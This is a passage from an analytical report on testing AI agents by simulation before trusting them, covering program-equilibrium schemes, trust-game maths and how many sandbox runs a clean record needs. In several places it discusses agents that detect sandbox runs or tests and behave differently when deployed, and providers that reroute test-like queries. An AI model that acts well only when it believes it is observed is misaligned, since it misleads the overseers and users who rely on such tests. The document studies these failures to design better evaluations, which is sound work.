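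But the test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. The test on long replies detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the replies. Alice should worry about this case most, because a change of checkpoint could easily look like it.

Another limitation is that an audit estimates what a service usually does, whereas Alice cares about one action. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers providers that substitute a model on only some queries or reroute queries that look like tests, and recommends questions that resemble ordinary traffic. That doesn't help if Bobble switches agents only for deals above $100,000 and no audit question involves such a deal. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that tests using the model's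 token probabilities give stronger guarantees than tests of its text, but not every service reveals those probabilities, and these tests also cover only the requests that someone checks. For a single large deal, Alice needs evidence attached to the action itself, such as a signature, a proof or a replay.

### Working without a copy

Bobble may refuse to share anything. Alice could then build a substitute from what she has seen of the agent's behaviour.

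In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate the opponent in repeated negotiations. In one game, a seller with a production cost of 43 haggles with a buyer who can spend up to 63. In the other, two agents trade resources that they value differently. Before each move, the agent thinks up five strategies and writes a message for each. A second language model reads the history of past rounds, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays the opponent's part. The agent simulates the rest of the negotiation for each message and sends the one with the best simulated result.

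The opponents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and could adapt from round to round. Liu and colleagues tried the method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, each in two roles per game. It raised the average reward in all 12 cases. It beat the alternatives in 11, though some margins were well within the error bars. The imitation also became more accurate as the history grew.

They prove a bound on the error that a poor imitation can cause in a plan's estimated value. For each of the opponent's moves, let ε be the largest gap between the probability that the imitation gives to any set of replies and the true probability. With rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1, the error is at most the sum of the ε's over the opponent's remaining moves. Bobble's agent makes only one move that matters, and Alice's payoffs from trusting it span $125,000, so with an ε of 0.1 her estimate could be off by up to $12,500.

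The bound is hard to meet because it needs a small ε in every situation, including ones the opponent has never faced. If Bobble's agent has honoured fifty small deals, an imitation of it will probably honour a large one, whether or not the real agent would. Liu and colleagues' prompt makes this worse by telling the imitator to assume the best outcome for its own side when unsure. That encourages useful experiments in repeated bargaining, but in a test of trustworthiness Alice would want the imitator to assume the worst.

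Another approach is to reconstruct the policy as a program. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can do this for 75 hidden programs that play five games, including poker and a snake game. In each of five rounds, the model sees the hidden program, its target, play 20 opponents. The model may also write up to five opponents to push the target into situations that reveal more about its policy. It then submits a program, and the researchers measure how much that program's actions differ from the target's in games the model hasn't seen.

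The twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the distance between a simple starter program and the target. Probing helped in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, mostly for the stronger models. Weaker ones often wasted their probes on an opponent that did nothing. When five models wrote strategies to beat 20 of the targets, all five won more often with the reconstructed code than with no information, and most often with the real code.

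Rahmani and colleagues point out that their targets are fixed programs that don't adapt, hide their strategy or react to probes. The programs are also fairly short, at most about 500 lines of code, and a neural policy may have no description that short. Stronger models will probably produce closer reconstructions, but two programs can behave identically in every observed game and still differ elsewhere. This matters more to Alice, who could lose everything if the reconstruction is wrong about one rare situation, than to a player who wants to win most games.

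## Stopping two agents from simulating each other forever

Alice can get an answer from a single run of Bobble's agent because the agent doesn't simulate her in turn. It acts only after she has handed over her savings, so it doesn't need to predict her choice. Kovarik and colleagues note that nested simulations don't arise when only one side simulates.

Suppose Alice and Bob play the donation game, and each submits a program that runs the other's program and makes the same move. Alice's program runs a copy of Bob's, which runs a copy of Alice's, and so on, so neither program ever produces a move.

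One way to prevent endless simulation is to have the players take turns. In an interview with Filan (2026) for *49*, an episode of an AI safety podcast, Oesterheld pointed out that the copying program works if one player submits it before the other chooses. If Alice goes first, Bob does best to submit a program that always cooperates, which Alice's program can run to the end. But Bob then has to act without running a test of his own.

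A time limit doesn't solve the problem. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes a program called BudgetBot, which runs the opponent for at most one second and defects if it has no answer by then. When two BudgetBots meet, each one's clock starts before the clocks in its simulations and so runs out first, and both players defect. A reader of the post suggested giving each program a fixed budget of computing steps to share with the simulations it starts. This guarantees that the simulations end, but an agent that can read its budget can detect that it isn't being simulated when the budget is full.

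### Cooperating now and then without looking

Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot ends the chain at random instead. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives pseudocode that amounts to this:

```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return Cooperate
    otherwise: return opponent(ε-grounded FairBot)
```

The last line runs the opponent's program with FairBot as its input and returns the move that program outputs. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. FairBot copies the opponent's simulated move instead.

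Suppose two of these programs meet and both use ε = 0.05. The chain has a 5% chance of stopping at each level, so the chance that it contains at least n nested runs is 0.95ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so eventually some copy cooperates without simulating. The copy simulating it then cooperates too, and so does every copy up to the real agent. The two programs therefore cooperate with certainty, even though each one cooperates without simulating only 5% of the time. Only one of them needs an ε above zero.

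The chain contains exactly n nested runs with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ, so the average number is (1 − ε)/ε. At ε = 0.05, the average is 19, with a 1% chance of about 90 or more. Each run has to wait for the one inside it, so if a run takes a minute, the average deal takes 19 minutes and one in a hundred takes an hour and a half or longer. An operator who stops any chain that goes past 30 runs and counts it as a defection would wrongly defect in one deal in five.

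Filan called the repeated simulation a little wasteful, and Oesterheld agreed. A compiler could detect that the opponent is another FairBot and draw the length of the simulation chain at random instead of running it. In the donation game it wouldn't even need the length, because copying a cooperative move any number of times still gives a cooperative move. But the compiler would have to identify the opponent from its code, which is hard with a neural policy.

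Does the opponent have a reason to cooperate? Let p be the probability that it cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so the opponent's expected payoff is

b(ε + (1 − ε)p) − cp.

An opponent that raises p from 0 to 1 loses c and gains b(1 − ε). Full cooperation is therefore a best response when b(1 − ε) ≥ c, or equivalently ε ≤ 1 − c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 2/3, which matches the bound Oesterheld gives for the same game with 1 added to every payoff. At ε = 0.05, an opponent that always cooperates gets 2 and one that always defects gets 0.15. FairBot loses 0.05 on average to the defector because it sometimes cooperates without simulating, which ensures that the chain of simulations ends.

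The incentive may disappear if the opponent can recognise a sandbox run, because p could then differ between the simulated copy and the real opponent.

The ε-grounded FairBot can also cooperate with programs that rely on proof. If the proof-based FairBot of Barasz and colleagues had a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, it would cooperate, and the ε-grounded program would then cooperate too, either outright or by copying. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. PrudentBot has a stricter condition. It also requires proof that its opponent defects against unconditional defectors, and the ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates with them. Oesterheld relaxes this condition so that the opponent only has to defect against them with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. For example, if ε = 0.05, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.96 would defect.

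### How errors build up

Two FairBots cooperate with certainty only if every copy passes the move on correctly. A short hand-written program will do this, but a neural policy might misread the result of a run or fail to act on it. Oesterheld's proofs don't cover such errors, so the figures below come from an original calculation, not a published result.

Suppose that each simulated move has a probability δ of being the opposite of what it should be, independently at each level. Let x be the probability that an agent cooperates with its copy. When it simulates, it sees a cooperative move with probability x(1 − δ) + (1 − x)δ. So

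x = ε + (1 − ε)[x(1 − δ) + (1 − x)δ],

and solving for x gives

x = (ε + (1 − ε)δ) / (ε + 2δ(1 − ε)).

With no errors, each agent's probability of cooperating, x, is 1. At ε = 0.05, an error rate of 1% lowers x to about 0.86, and an error rate of 5% lowers it to 0.67. The two real agents run separate chains of simulations, so with 5% errors they both cooperate in only 45% of deals.

Small errors do this much damage because each level adds another chance of a reversal. With 5% errors, a move that has passed through 19 levels is still the cooperative one only 57% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss. A larger ε shortens the chain but gives more away to an opponent that always defects:

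| ε | Average nested runs | Cooperation with a copy, 1% errors | Cooperation with a copy, 5% errors | Cooperation with a constant defector, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 67% | 55% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 86% | 67% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 96% | 86% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 99% | 93% | 43% |

The best ε depends on the opponents. Suppose the error rate is 5% and every opponent is either a copy of the agent, with the same ε, or a constant defector. An agent with an ε of 0.2 then earns more than one with an ε of 0.05 unless more than about 72% of opponents are defectors. So designers of neural agents should probably choose a larger ε than the theory for perfect programs suggests.

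If an agent treats a crashed run as a defection, errors can only turn cooperation into defection, and x becomes ε/(ε + δ(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.05, x is 84% with a 1% error rate and 51% with a 5% error rate.

Errors do less harm to the incentive to cooperate. With errors in both directions and ε = 0.05, an opponent still gains by cooperating more often until about 32% of simulated moves are wrong. But two error-prone FairBots are no longer in equilibrium. With 5% errors, each earns 1.34 against the other, and either could earn 1.86 by always cooperating, because it would stop copying defections caused by errors. If both switched, a defector could exploit either of them.

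### When one simulation is not enough

Now suppose there are three players and each wants to simulate both of the others. At ε = 0.05, every run starts 1.9 more runs on average, so there are about 600 at the tenth level. Let f be the probability that the whole process ends. It ends if the agent acts at once or if both of its simulations end, so

f = ε + (1 − ε)f².

The solutions are f = 1 and f = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that for any ε below one half, the true probability of reaching a decision is no higher than the smaller solution. At ε = 0.05 the smaller solution is 5.3%, so about 19 deals in 20 would never reach a decision. An ε of one half or more avoids this, but the agents would then cooperate blindly at least half the time.

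Cooper and colleagues prove that the process can go on forever whenever each agent starts more than one simulation on average, regardless of the number of players. So if two such agents simulate each other, neither can run the other ten times to estimate how often it cooperates.

FairBot also can't add a second run to check whether its opponent would still cooperate after a defection. That check would let it exploit unconditional cooperators, with which it otherwise cooperates. Oesterheld told Filan that exploiting them isn't obviously wise. A sophisticated player might pick its program at random from a list that starts with an unconditional cooperator, followed by a program that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the first. An agent that exploits the first program would then lose the cooperation of the second.

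If only one side simulates, it can use as many runs as it likes, and the number of runs can determine whether the other side gains by cheating. In a trust game from Cooper and colleagues, one player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the other player. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and the receiver can keep everything or return $4. Suppose the receiver keeps everything with probability q. If the sender requires one honest simulated run before sending, the receiver's expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q). This is highest at q = 1/4, where it is 2.25, compared with 2 for a receiver that is always honest. If the sender requires two honest runs, the payoff is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is highest at q = 0, so the receiver no longer gains by cheating.

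Three players can sometimes sustain cooperation with only one simulation each. In Cooper and colleagues' three-player prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and a defector keeps 2 for itself. Each program acts like FairBot but picks one of the other two at random to simulate. If one player switches to defecting with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). The deviating player gains nothing as long as ε is at most 1/3.

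This works because a defection punishes everybody, so nobody has to work out who defected first. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 are tempted to defect, and player 1 can punish one of them only by transferring money from that player to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have been cheating or responding to a defection by player 3. Player 1 can't tell which from one simulation, so it doesn't know whom to punish.

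### Giving every agent the same random numbers

Cooper and colleagues prevent endless simulation by making all the simulations stop at the same point. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first number below ε. If that number is first on the list, the program acts at once. Otherwise, the program simulates one earlier round for each number before that one.

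Suppose ε = 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. The fourth number is the first one below ε, so there are three rounds to simulate. In each round, the program runs every player's program, including its own, on a shortened list:

1. In round 1 the list starts at 0.02, so all the programs act at once.
2. In round 2 it starts at 0.88, and the programs can take account of round 1.
3. In round 3 it starts at 0.31, and the programs can take account of rounds 1 and 2.

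The real program then chooses its move based on all three rounds. The simulations can't go on forever, because each one gets a shorter list than the program that started it. A simulated program also can't determine from its list whether numbers were removed from the front.

The scheme is practical only if the programs store their results. To work out round 3, a program simulates rounds 1 and 2, and to simulate round 2 it has to simulate round 1 again. With three players and 19 earlier rounds, the full tree contains about 275 billion runs, but only 57 are different. Cooper and colleagues prove that without storage, the expected running time is infinite if at least two programs have an ε below one half. Storage makes it finite, provided the programs themselves run quickly enough.

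They then prove a folk theorem, a result that almost any reasonable outcome can be an equilibrium. Unlike Tennenholtz's earlier folk theorem for program equilibria, theirs also allows payoffs that the players can reach only by coordinating their actions, but each player must get strictly more than the minimum that the others can force on it. It covers games with any number of players, including those in which the players have to identify a cheat.

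For this to work, the programs must treat private randomness with suspicion. If a simulated program reads its own random numbers, the others can detect that it did so but can't see the numbers, and they can punish it. This could be awkward for an agent with a legitimate reason for secrecy, such as choosing a password, an example Oesterheld discussed with Filan. If the agent chooses its password using the shared random numbers, everyone can work it out, and only the threat of punishment stops them from using it.

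The players also have to agree on the list and on ε. If their values of ε differ, the programs still halt, but they no longer closely match a repeated game. Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that needing this coordination is a disadvantage compared with the original FairBot, which doesn't need it.

The players could generate the list themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player put a random string of bits in its program. The programs then take the bitwise XOR of the strings and use the result as a seed to generate the list. A single player can't bias the result if the others choose at random and it can't see their strings before choosing its own. A hash commitment would keep the strings hidden until every player has chosen. However, a seed of limited length allows only a limited number of rounds, and a program that knew it was in the last possible round could safely defect. The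 hope is that with a long enough seed, finding that round would take too much computation to be worthwhile.

### What goes wrong with separate random numbers

Without a shared source of random numbers, each program can use its own list and pass shortened versions of it to the programs it simulates. The simulations still end, but Alice's program simulates Bob's using her numbers, while Bob's actual program uses different ones. Her simulations therefore show what Bob's program might do, which can differ from what it will do. Two players who simulate the same opponent can also get different results.

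Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third one does, but one pirate hiring a lawyer isn't enough to stop a defector.

Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4 and takes the random number for this choice from a part of the list that no simulation removes. Within any one pirate's simulations, pirate 1 then either defects in every round or in none. Pirates 2 and 3 each see the defection with probability 3/4, independently of one another, so both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 gets 9 in those cases. In the rest, pirate 1 gets 14 after defecting and 10 after cooperating. The average is

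9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75,

which is better than the 10 from cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues go on to prove that no set of programs that only simulate one another can sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness. With shared randomness, the pirates can all cooperate in equilibrium.

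The donation game avoids this problem because the effects of the players' actions on the payoffs are additive. Cooper and colleagues prove that in such games, separate random numbers support any payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, again provided that each player gets strictly more than the others can force on it. It then doesn't matter whether the players punish a cheat at the same moment. The game with the transfers between players 2 and 3 is also additive, and full cooperation in it is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

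Trust games are usually different, because the receiver's choice matters only if the sender sends the money. In the $3 game above, programs that simulate each other in this way can't sustain an honest outcome without shared randomness, but a sender that runs a simple receiver twice can sustain one. One-sided testing may therefore be both simpler and better for deals like Alice's.

### Simulating the whole encounter together

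The agents could instead watch one simulation together. A trusted third party, such as Cecile in the charity example, runs copies of both agents against each other and shows the result to the real agents before they choose.

With one simulation, this doesn't lead to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that sees a simulation result knows it is in the real encounter, where nothing it does can affect the other agent's move, so it defects even if the simulated agents cooperated. Kovarik and colleagues liken this to a prisoner's dilemma played twice in which only the second round counts, and mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome.

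One proposal is recursive joint simulation, in which the agents watch a simulation of themselves before they act, and the simulated agents do the same at every level. The nesting ends because each attempt to start a simulation fails with some probability r. At r = 0.01, there are 99 nested simulations on average. The deepest pair of agents acts without seeing a simulation. The pair above sees that result and acts, the next pair sees both results, and so on up to the real agents. Only the real agents' moves affect the payoffs.

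An agent can count the results it has seen, but it doesn't know how many levels of simulation are above it. However many results it has seen, the probability that it is in the real encounter is r. The setting therefore resembles a repeated game in which each round has probability r of being the last, the players don't know which round is last, and only the outcome of the last round counts.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that a repeated game in which only the last round pays has the same expected payoffs as an ordinary repeated game, which pays in every round, if the ordinary game's payoffs are multiplied by r, the probability that the game stops after each round. When only the last round pays, round k counts if the game continues k − 1 times and then stops, which happens with probability (1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹r. In the ordinary game, the players reach round k with probability (1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹, so multiplying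 its payoff by r gives the round the same weight. Every pair of strategies therefore earns the same in both games, so the equilibria are the same too.

One of these equilibria uses grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until somebody defects and defects from then on. In the donation game, an agent that has seen only cooperation can expect 2 if it continues to cooperate. If it defects, it gets 3 with probability r, because it may be in the real encounter. Otherwise the agents above it see the defection and stop cooperating, and it gets 0. Cooperation is therefore best as long as 3r ≤ 2, or in general r ≤ 1 − c/b, which is the same condition as for ε-grounded FairBot.

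Grim trigger would work badly for agents that make mistakes. Suppose each agent that means to cooperate defects by mistake 1% of the time. At r = 0.01, the real agents would see a record with no defections only about 34% of the time (another original calculation). A more forgiving strategy could do better, because each agent sees the whole record and can overlook a single defection. The basic FairBot sees only one simulated move, so it can't tell whether a defection was an occasional mistake or the opponent's usual behavior.

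### Why unfair outcomes are possible too

A repeated game has many equilibria, and recursive joint simulation has all of them too. Both agents could always defect, or one could use grim trigger to extort the other. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, one agent demands that its partner cooperate while it defects whenever the number of nested simulations is a multiple of ten. If the partner refuses, both defect from then on.

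In the donation game with r = 0.01, this demand gives the extorting agent about 2.10 and its partner 1.69. If the extorting agent demands the same right for every even number, the payoffs are about 2.50 and 0.49. The partner still does better by accepting, because it would otherwise get 0.

Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to make everyone better off in practice, because players have to delegate their decision to an agent the device can simulate, and they will probably do so only if they expect to gain. This is a reasonable argument against expecting outcomes worse than no deal, but it doesn't ensure a fair division, since a player who expects 0.49 still has a reason to take part. Oesterheld told Filan that game theorists often welcome folk theorems, but that "anything can happen" includes many bad outcomes. Having many equilibria also makes it harder for players to settle on the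 same one.

A known limit on the number of simulations can prevent any cooperation. Suppose everyone knows that the device never runs more than 50 nested simulations. Agents that see 50 results know they are in the real encounter, so they defect. Agents that see 49 know that any agent that sees 50 will defect anyway, so they defect too, and the same reasoning continues down to the agents that see nothing. An uncertain limit can avoid this. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a human overseer who has to pull a lever for each new simulation and loses patience at some unpredictable point. Any real budget has an upper limit, so it helps if the agents don't know what it is.

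### What a neural policy would have to accept as input

The papers behind these schemes prove their results for idealised programs or players and don't test them on neural networks. To use one of the schemes, a neural policy would need inputs that an ordinary agent doesn't receive:

| Scheme | What the agent must accept |
|---|---|
| ε-grounded FairBot | The opponent's program, or a way to run it |
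| Programs with shared randomness | The other programs, a common random seed and a record of simulated rounds |
| Programs with separate randomness | The other programs, its own random seed and a record of simulated rounds |
| Recursive joint simulation | A record of simulated rounds |

The opponent's program is the difficult part of ε-grounded FairBot, unless the agents act through readable code, as Lin and colleagues propose. If the policy has to stay a network, a simple design would wrap it in ordinary code. The code would toss the coin and run the opponent, and the network would receive only the simulated move. The network would still have to act on that move, because the opponent simulates the whole agent, not just the code.

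The schemes with random lists also require an agent to take its random choices from the seed it receives, even when another player supplies that seed. With shared randomness, Alice's and Carol's simulations of Bob's agent must also match. A language-model agent could meet this condition only with the kind of deterministic serving software that Thinking Machines Lab and others have developed.

Recursive joint simulation requires the least of the network. The record can be a list of past moves in the prompt, and neither agent has to see the other's weights or run the other itself. But both owners have to trust whoever runs the device, and the prompt must look the same at every level, which may be hard to arrange. An empty record must not reveal that an agent is in a simulation, so in 1% of cases the device has to give the real agents an empty record too, and they have to cooperate without having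 seen any past moves.

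## Choosing the number of runs and the threshold for cooperating

A neural policy usually samples its actions, so a sandbox run shows one draw from a distribution. If Bob's agent cooperates 85% of the time, it will probably cooperate in a single sandbox run but may still defect in the real encounter.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much a model's replies vary between runs. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each with different seeds and temperatures, and used a judge model to classify each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, got more than one verdict. At temperature 1, the verdicts on five attempts that differed only in their seed were not all the same for 13% to 24% of requests. At temperature zero the figure was 5% to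 12%, though some of this variation came from the judge. Honouring a deal is a different behaviour from refusing a harmful request, but the sampling works in the same way.

If the simulator has the opponent's random seed, its exact inputs and software that gives repeatable results, it can learn the exact action the opponent will take (pure-strategy simulation). Otherwise, it can learn only the probability of each action (mixed-strategy simulation).

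In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if Bob's robot picks each move a third of the time, pure-strategy simulation lets Alice win every round, but knowing only the probabilities doesn't help her. If Bob instead randomly picks one of three robots, each of which always plays a different move, both kinds of simulation reveal the move.

### Why trust can collapse

In their paper on unpredictable randomisation, Kovařík and colleagues analyse a trust game in which this difference decides the outcome. Bob's robot offers Alice an investment. If she lends it $100,000 and it cooperates, she and Bob make $20,000 each. If it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. Alice can also decline, in which case neither gains anything, or pay $2,000 to simulate the robot before deciding. With pure-strategy simulation, this game has the same kind of equilibrium as the deal with Bobble, in which the robot rarely defects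 and both sides profit. Now suppose Alice can learn only the robot's cooperation rate, q.

If the robot cooperates with probability q, trusting it is worth 20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100 to Alice, in thousands of dollars, and her trust is worth 20q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 80q to Bob. Bob does better with a robot that cooperates 99% of the time than with one that always cooperates, because Alice will still trust it. He can lower the rate further. At 102/120, or 85%, Alice just recovers her fee, but she has already paid it when she decides whether to trust the robot, so she will trust any robot that cooperates at least 100/120 of the time, about 83.3%. Bob submits that robot and expects 33.3 instead of 20.

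Alice now gains nothing by trusting the robot and has lost 2 on the simulation, so she would rather not simulate. But if she doesn't simulate, Bob does best with a robot that always defects, and she walks out. Lowering the fee doesn't help unless it falls to zero.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the simulated player sees the simulator's choice before acting, mixed-strategy simulation never adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the original ones. They assume that the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both. The simulated player can treat the simulator as badly as possible after every choice except the one it wants, and only slightly better after that one. The simulator then gains too little to make simulating worthwhile. Alice's deal with Bobble has this structure, since the agent acts only after it has received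 her savings. Bobble could cut the agent's cooperation rate to 80% before Alice would refuse.

### How partial trust helps

The result changes if Alice can trust the robot partially without the robot knowing. In the example from Kovařík and colleagues, she secretly registers the business in a country with higher taxes and safer banks. This reduces the profit, but also the amount that the robot can steal:

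| Alice's choice | Her payoff if the robot cooperates | Her payoff if it defects | Bob's payoff if the robot cooperates | Bob's payoff if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust fully | 20 | −100 | 20 | 100 |
| Trust partially | 10 | −25 | 10 | 25 |
| Walk out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full trust is at least as good for Alice as partial trust if 120q − 100 is at least 35q − 25, so q must be at least 75/85, or about 88%. (The paper prints the fraction as 75/10, evidently a typo.) Below that rate she switches to partial trust, which is worse for Bob, so he doesn't lower q any further. At 88% Alice expects 5.9 from trusting the robot, which is enough to cover a small simulation cost.

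Alice still needs a reason to simulate, so in equilibrium Bob sometimes submits a robot that always defects, and Alice sometimes skips the simulation and partially trusts him. With a fee of 2, Bob submits the defecting robot 8% of the time and Alice simulates 31% of the time. Her expected payoff is about 3.4 and his is about 17.2. Alice benefits from this arrangement at any fee below about 4.8.

Partial trust has to offer a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust does. Here the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. If Alice simply lent half as much, she would halve both her gain and her loss, and the threshold would still be 83.3%. The general theorem also requires that Bob gain enough from full trust to make it worth earning.

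Alice walking out is also still an equilibrium. With mixed-strategy simulation, every equilibrium of the original game remains one at any positive fee, because if Bob always submits the same robot, Alice already knows what she would learn by simulating it.

### Coordination and privacy

Simulation can also help when players have to both coordinate and trust each other. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice and Bob's robot each choose one of two ventures or opt out. They get nothing if they choose different ventures, and a player who opts out gets 1. If they choose the same venture, they play a trust game. If Bob's robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it defects, Bob gets 40 and Alice loses 99. If Alice walks out of the trust game, she gets 9 in one venture and 10 in the other, and Bob loses 99.

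Without simulation, both players opt out. With a fee of 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which Bob's robot chooses Alice's preferred venture with probability 0.9 and Bob's with probability 0.1. Alice nearly always simulates to find out which venture to join. Her expected payoff is 9, and Bob's is about 21.7. Bob can't reduce her payoff to zero, because she can leave either venture with a decent payoff. In games that require only coordination, simulation can prevent the worst failures, but it doesn't improve on successful coordination.

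Privacy can make mixed-strategy simulation better than pure-strategy simulation, even though pure-strategy simulation is more powerful. Kovařík and colleagues add the password from the startup example to the partial-trust game and let Bob opt out beforehand. Both players can then gain from mixed-strategy simulation, but with pure-strategy simulation Bob opts out. So an owner who withholds the seed might be protecting a secret that the deal depends on, and the simulator shouldn't take it as a sign of bad faith.

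### Fixing the rule in advance

The collapse in the basic trust game depends on the assumption that Alice ignores the fee once she has paid it and then makes her best reply. She could avoid the collapse by committing to a stricter rule before Bob chooses his robot. The calculations below on such rules are this report's own inferences from the published payoffs, not results from Kovařík and colleagues.

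Suppose Alice commits to simulating the robot and trusting it only if it cooperates at least 95% of the time. Bob then submits a robot that cooperates 95% of the time and expects 24, while Alice expects 12 after the fee. She could even demand 100% and get 18, since Bob would rather have 20 than nothing.

The difficulty is convincing Bob that Alice will follow the rule. If he submits a 99% robot anyway, she can make an expected 18.8 by accepting it, and he may count on her doing so. She might also be tempted to skip the simulation if she is sure the robot will pass. The rule works only if something holds her to it, such as a third party that controls the money, a published program that makes the decision for her, or a reputation she would lose by making exceptions.

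Alice could instead commit to copying what she sees, and trust the robot only if it cooperates in every one of n sandbox runs. If the runs are independent of each other and of the real encounter, the robot passes with probability qⁿ. Bob's expected payoff is qⁿ(100 − 80q), which is highest at q = 1.25n/(n + 1), or at 1 if that is smaller:

| Clean runs required | Bob's best cooperation rate | Chance of passing | Alice's payoff before fees | Bob's payoff |
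|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% | −15.6 | 31.3 |
| 2 | 83.3% | 69.4% | 0 | 23.1 |
| 3 | 93.8% | 82.4% | 10.3 | 20.6 |
| 4 or more | 100% | 100% | 20 | 20 |

Copying a single run is worse for Alice than walking out, but with four runs Bob does best with a robot that always cooperates. If he lets it defect 1% of the time, he gains about 0.8 when the deal goes ahead, but with n runs he also adds about n percentage points to the risk of losing a deal worth 20. The expected loss outweighs the gain once n reaches 4. In general, the number of runs must be at least the extra gain from defecting divided by the gain from cooperating. Bobble would need five runs, because it gains 25 by being honest and an extra 125 by stealing. The rule gives two runs for the $3 trust game from Cooper and colleagues, which matches their result.

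In the donation game, one copied run is enough, as with the ε-grounded FairBot. The opponent saves the same amount by defecting whether or not the simulator cooperates. In the trust game, the robot can defect only if Alice has trusted it, so it gains by passing the test and then defecting.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a harder case, in which the agent would rather not be deployed than cooperate. The tester commits to a number of tests and a rule for passing, and the agent can't tell a test from the real task or remember earlier tests. Suppose the agent must cooperate in every test to pass, and in the real task it gains 9 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. With ten tests, its best strategy is to cooperate 82% of the time, which gives it a 13% chance of passing. With 30 tests, its chance of passing is less than 2%. An agent that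 wants the same outcome as the tester always passes, so more tests separate the two kinds of agent better.

Chen and colleagues prove that a tester who can't commit can still screen out bad agents in this way, but can't get the full benefit of making a bad agent behave well. If the agent does remember its tests, the tester can randomise the number of tests so that the agent can't tell whether it is still being tested. This works only if the tester can commit, since the tester must sometimes deploy an agent that is certain to defect.

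### How much evidence a clean record provides

If the robot's policy is already fixed, these rules can't influence it, and Alice has to estimate how often it defects.

An opponent that defects at rate d passes n independent runs without a defection with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. This probability is below 5% when d is above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so n clean runs exclude those rates at 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction, and warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless. For more than 30 runs, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives 3/n as an approximation.

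| Defection rate to exclude | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Alice's limit with Bobble) | 14 | 21 |
| 16.7% (her limit with Bob's robot) | 17 | 26 |
| 11.8% (the full-trust limit when partial trust is possible) | 24 | 37 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Seventeen runs without a defection are enough to show that trusting Bob's robot is profitable on average, but Alice needs 299 to rule out a defection rate of 1% or more. If each run cost $2,000, even 17 would cost more than the deal could earn her. But if most of the cost is in building the sandbox, a few hundred more runs may be cheap.

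The 95% is the chance that 17 runs will catch a robot that defects one time in six, not the chance that a robot that passes is trustworthy. Suppose nine in ten robots on the market defect one time in six and the rest never do. Only 4.5% of the defecting robots would pass all 17 runs, but because there are so many of them, they would still make up 29% of the robots that pass.

For one of the models, Larsen recommends a single reply at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. These numbers are meant to identify the verdict that a model gives most often, which is much easier than estimating how often it defects. Three runs without a defection rule out only defection rates above 63%.

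Demanding a perfect record can also be too strict. A well-meaning agent that makes a mistake 1% of the time will fail a 17-run test 16% of the time and a 299-run test 95% of the time. Alice could instead allow one defection in 27 runs. Like the 17-run test, this excludes a defection rate of one in six at 95% confidence, but the well-meaning agent fails only 3% of the time. A strategic Bob would take advantage of the leeway, but his best robot would defect in only about 0.65% of encounters, and Alice would lose about 0.8 per deal.

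Estimating the actual cooperation rate takes many more runs. According to *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025), the number of observations needed to learn a random strategy grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. For a robot that cooperates about 85% of the time, Alice would need about 200 runs to get within 5 percentage points and about 1,200 to get within 2. The theory of mixed-strategy simulation assumes she learns the rate exactly for a single fee. Kovařík and colleagues leave for future work tests that use several random samples.

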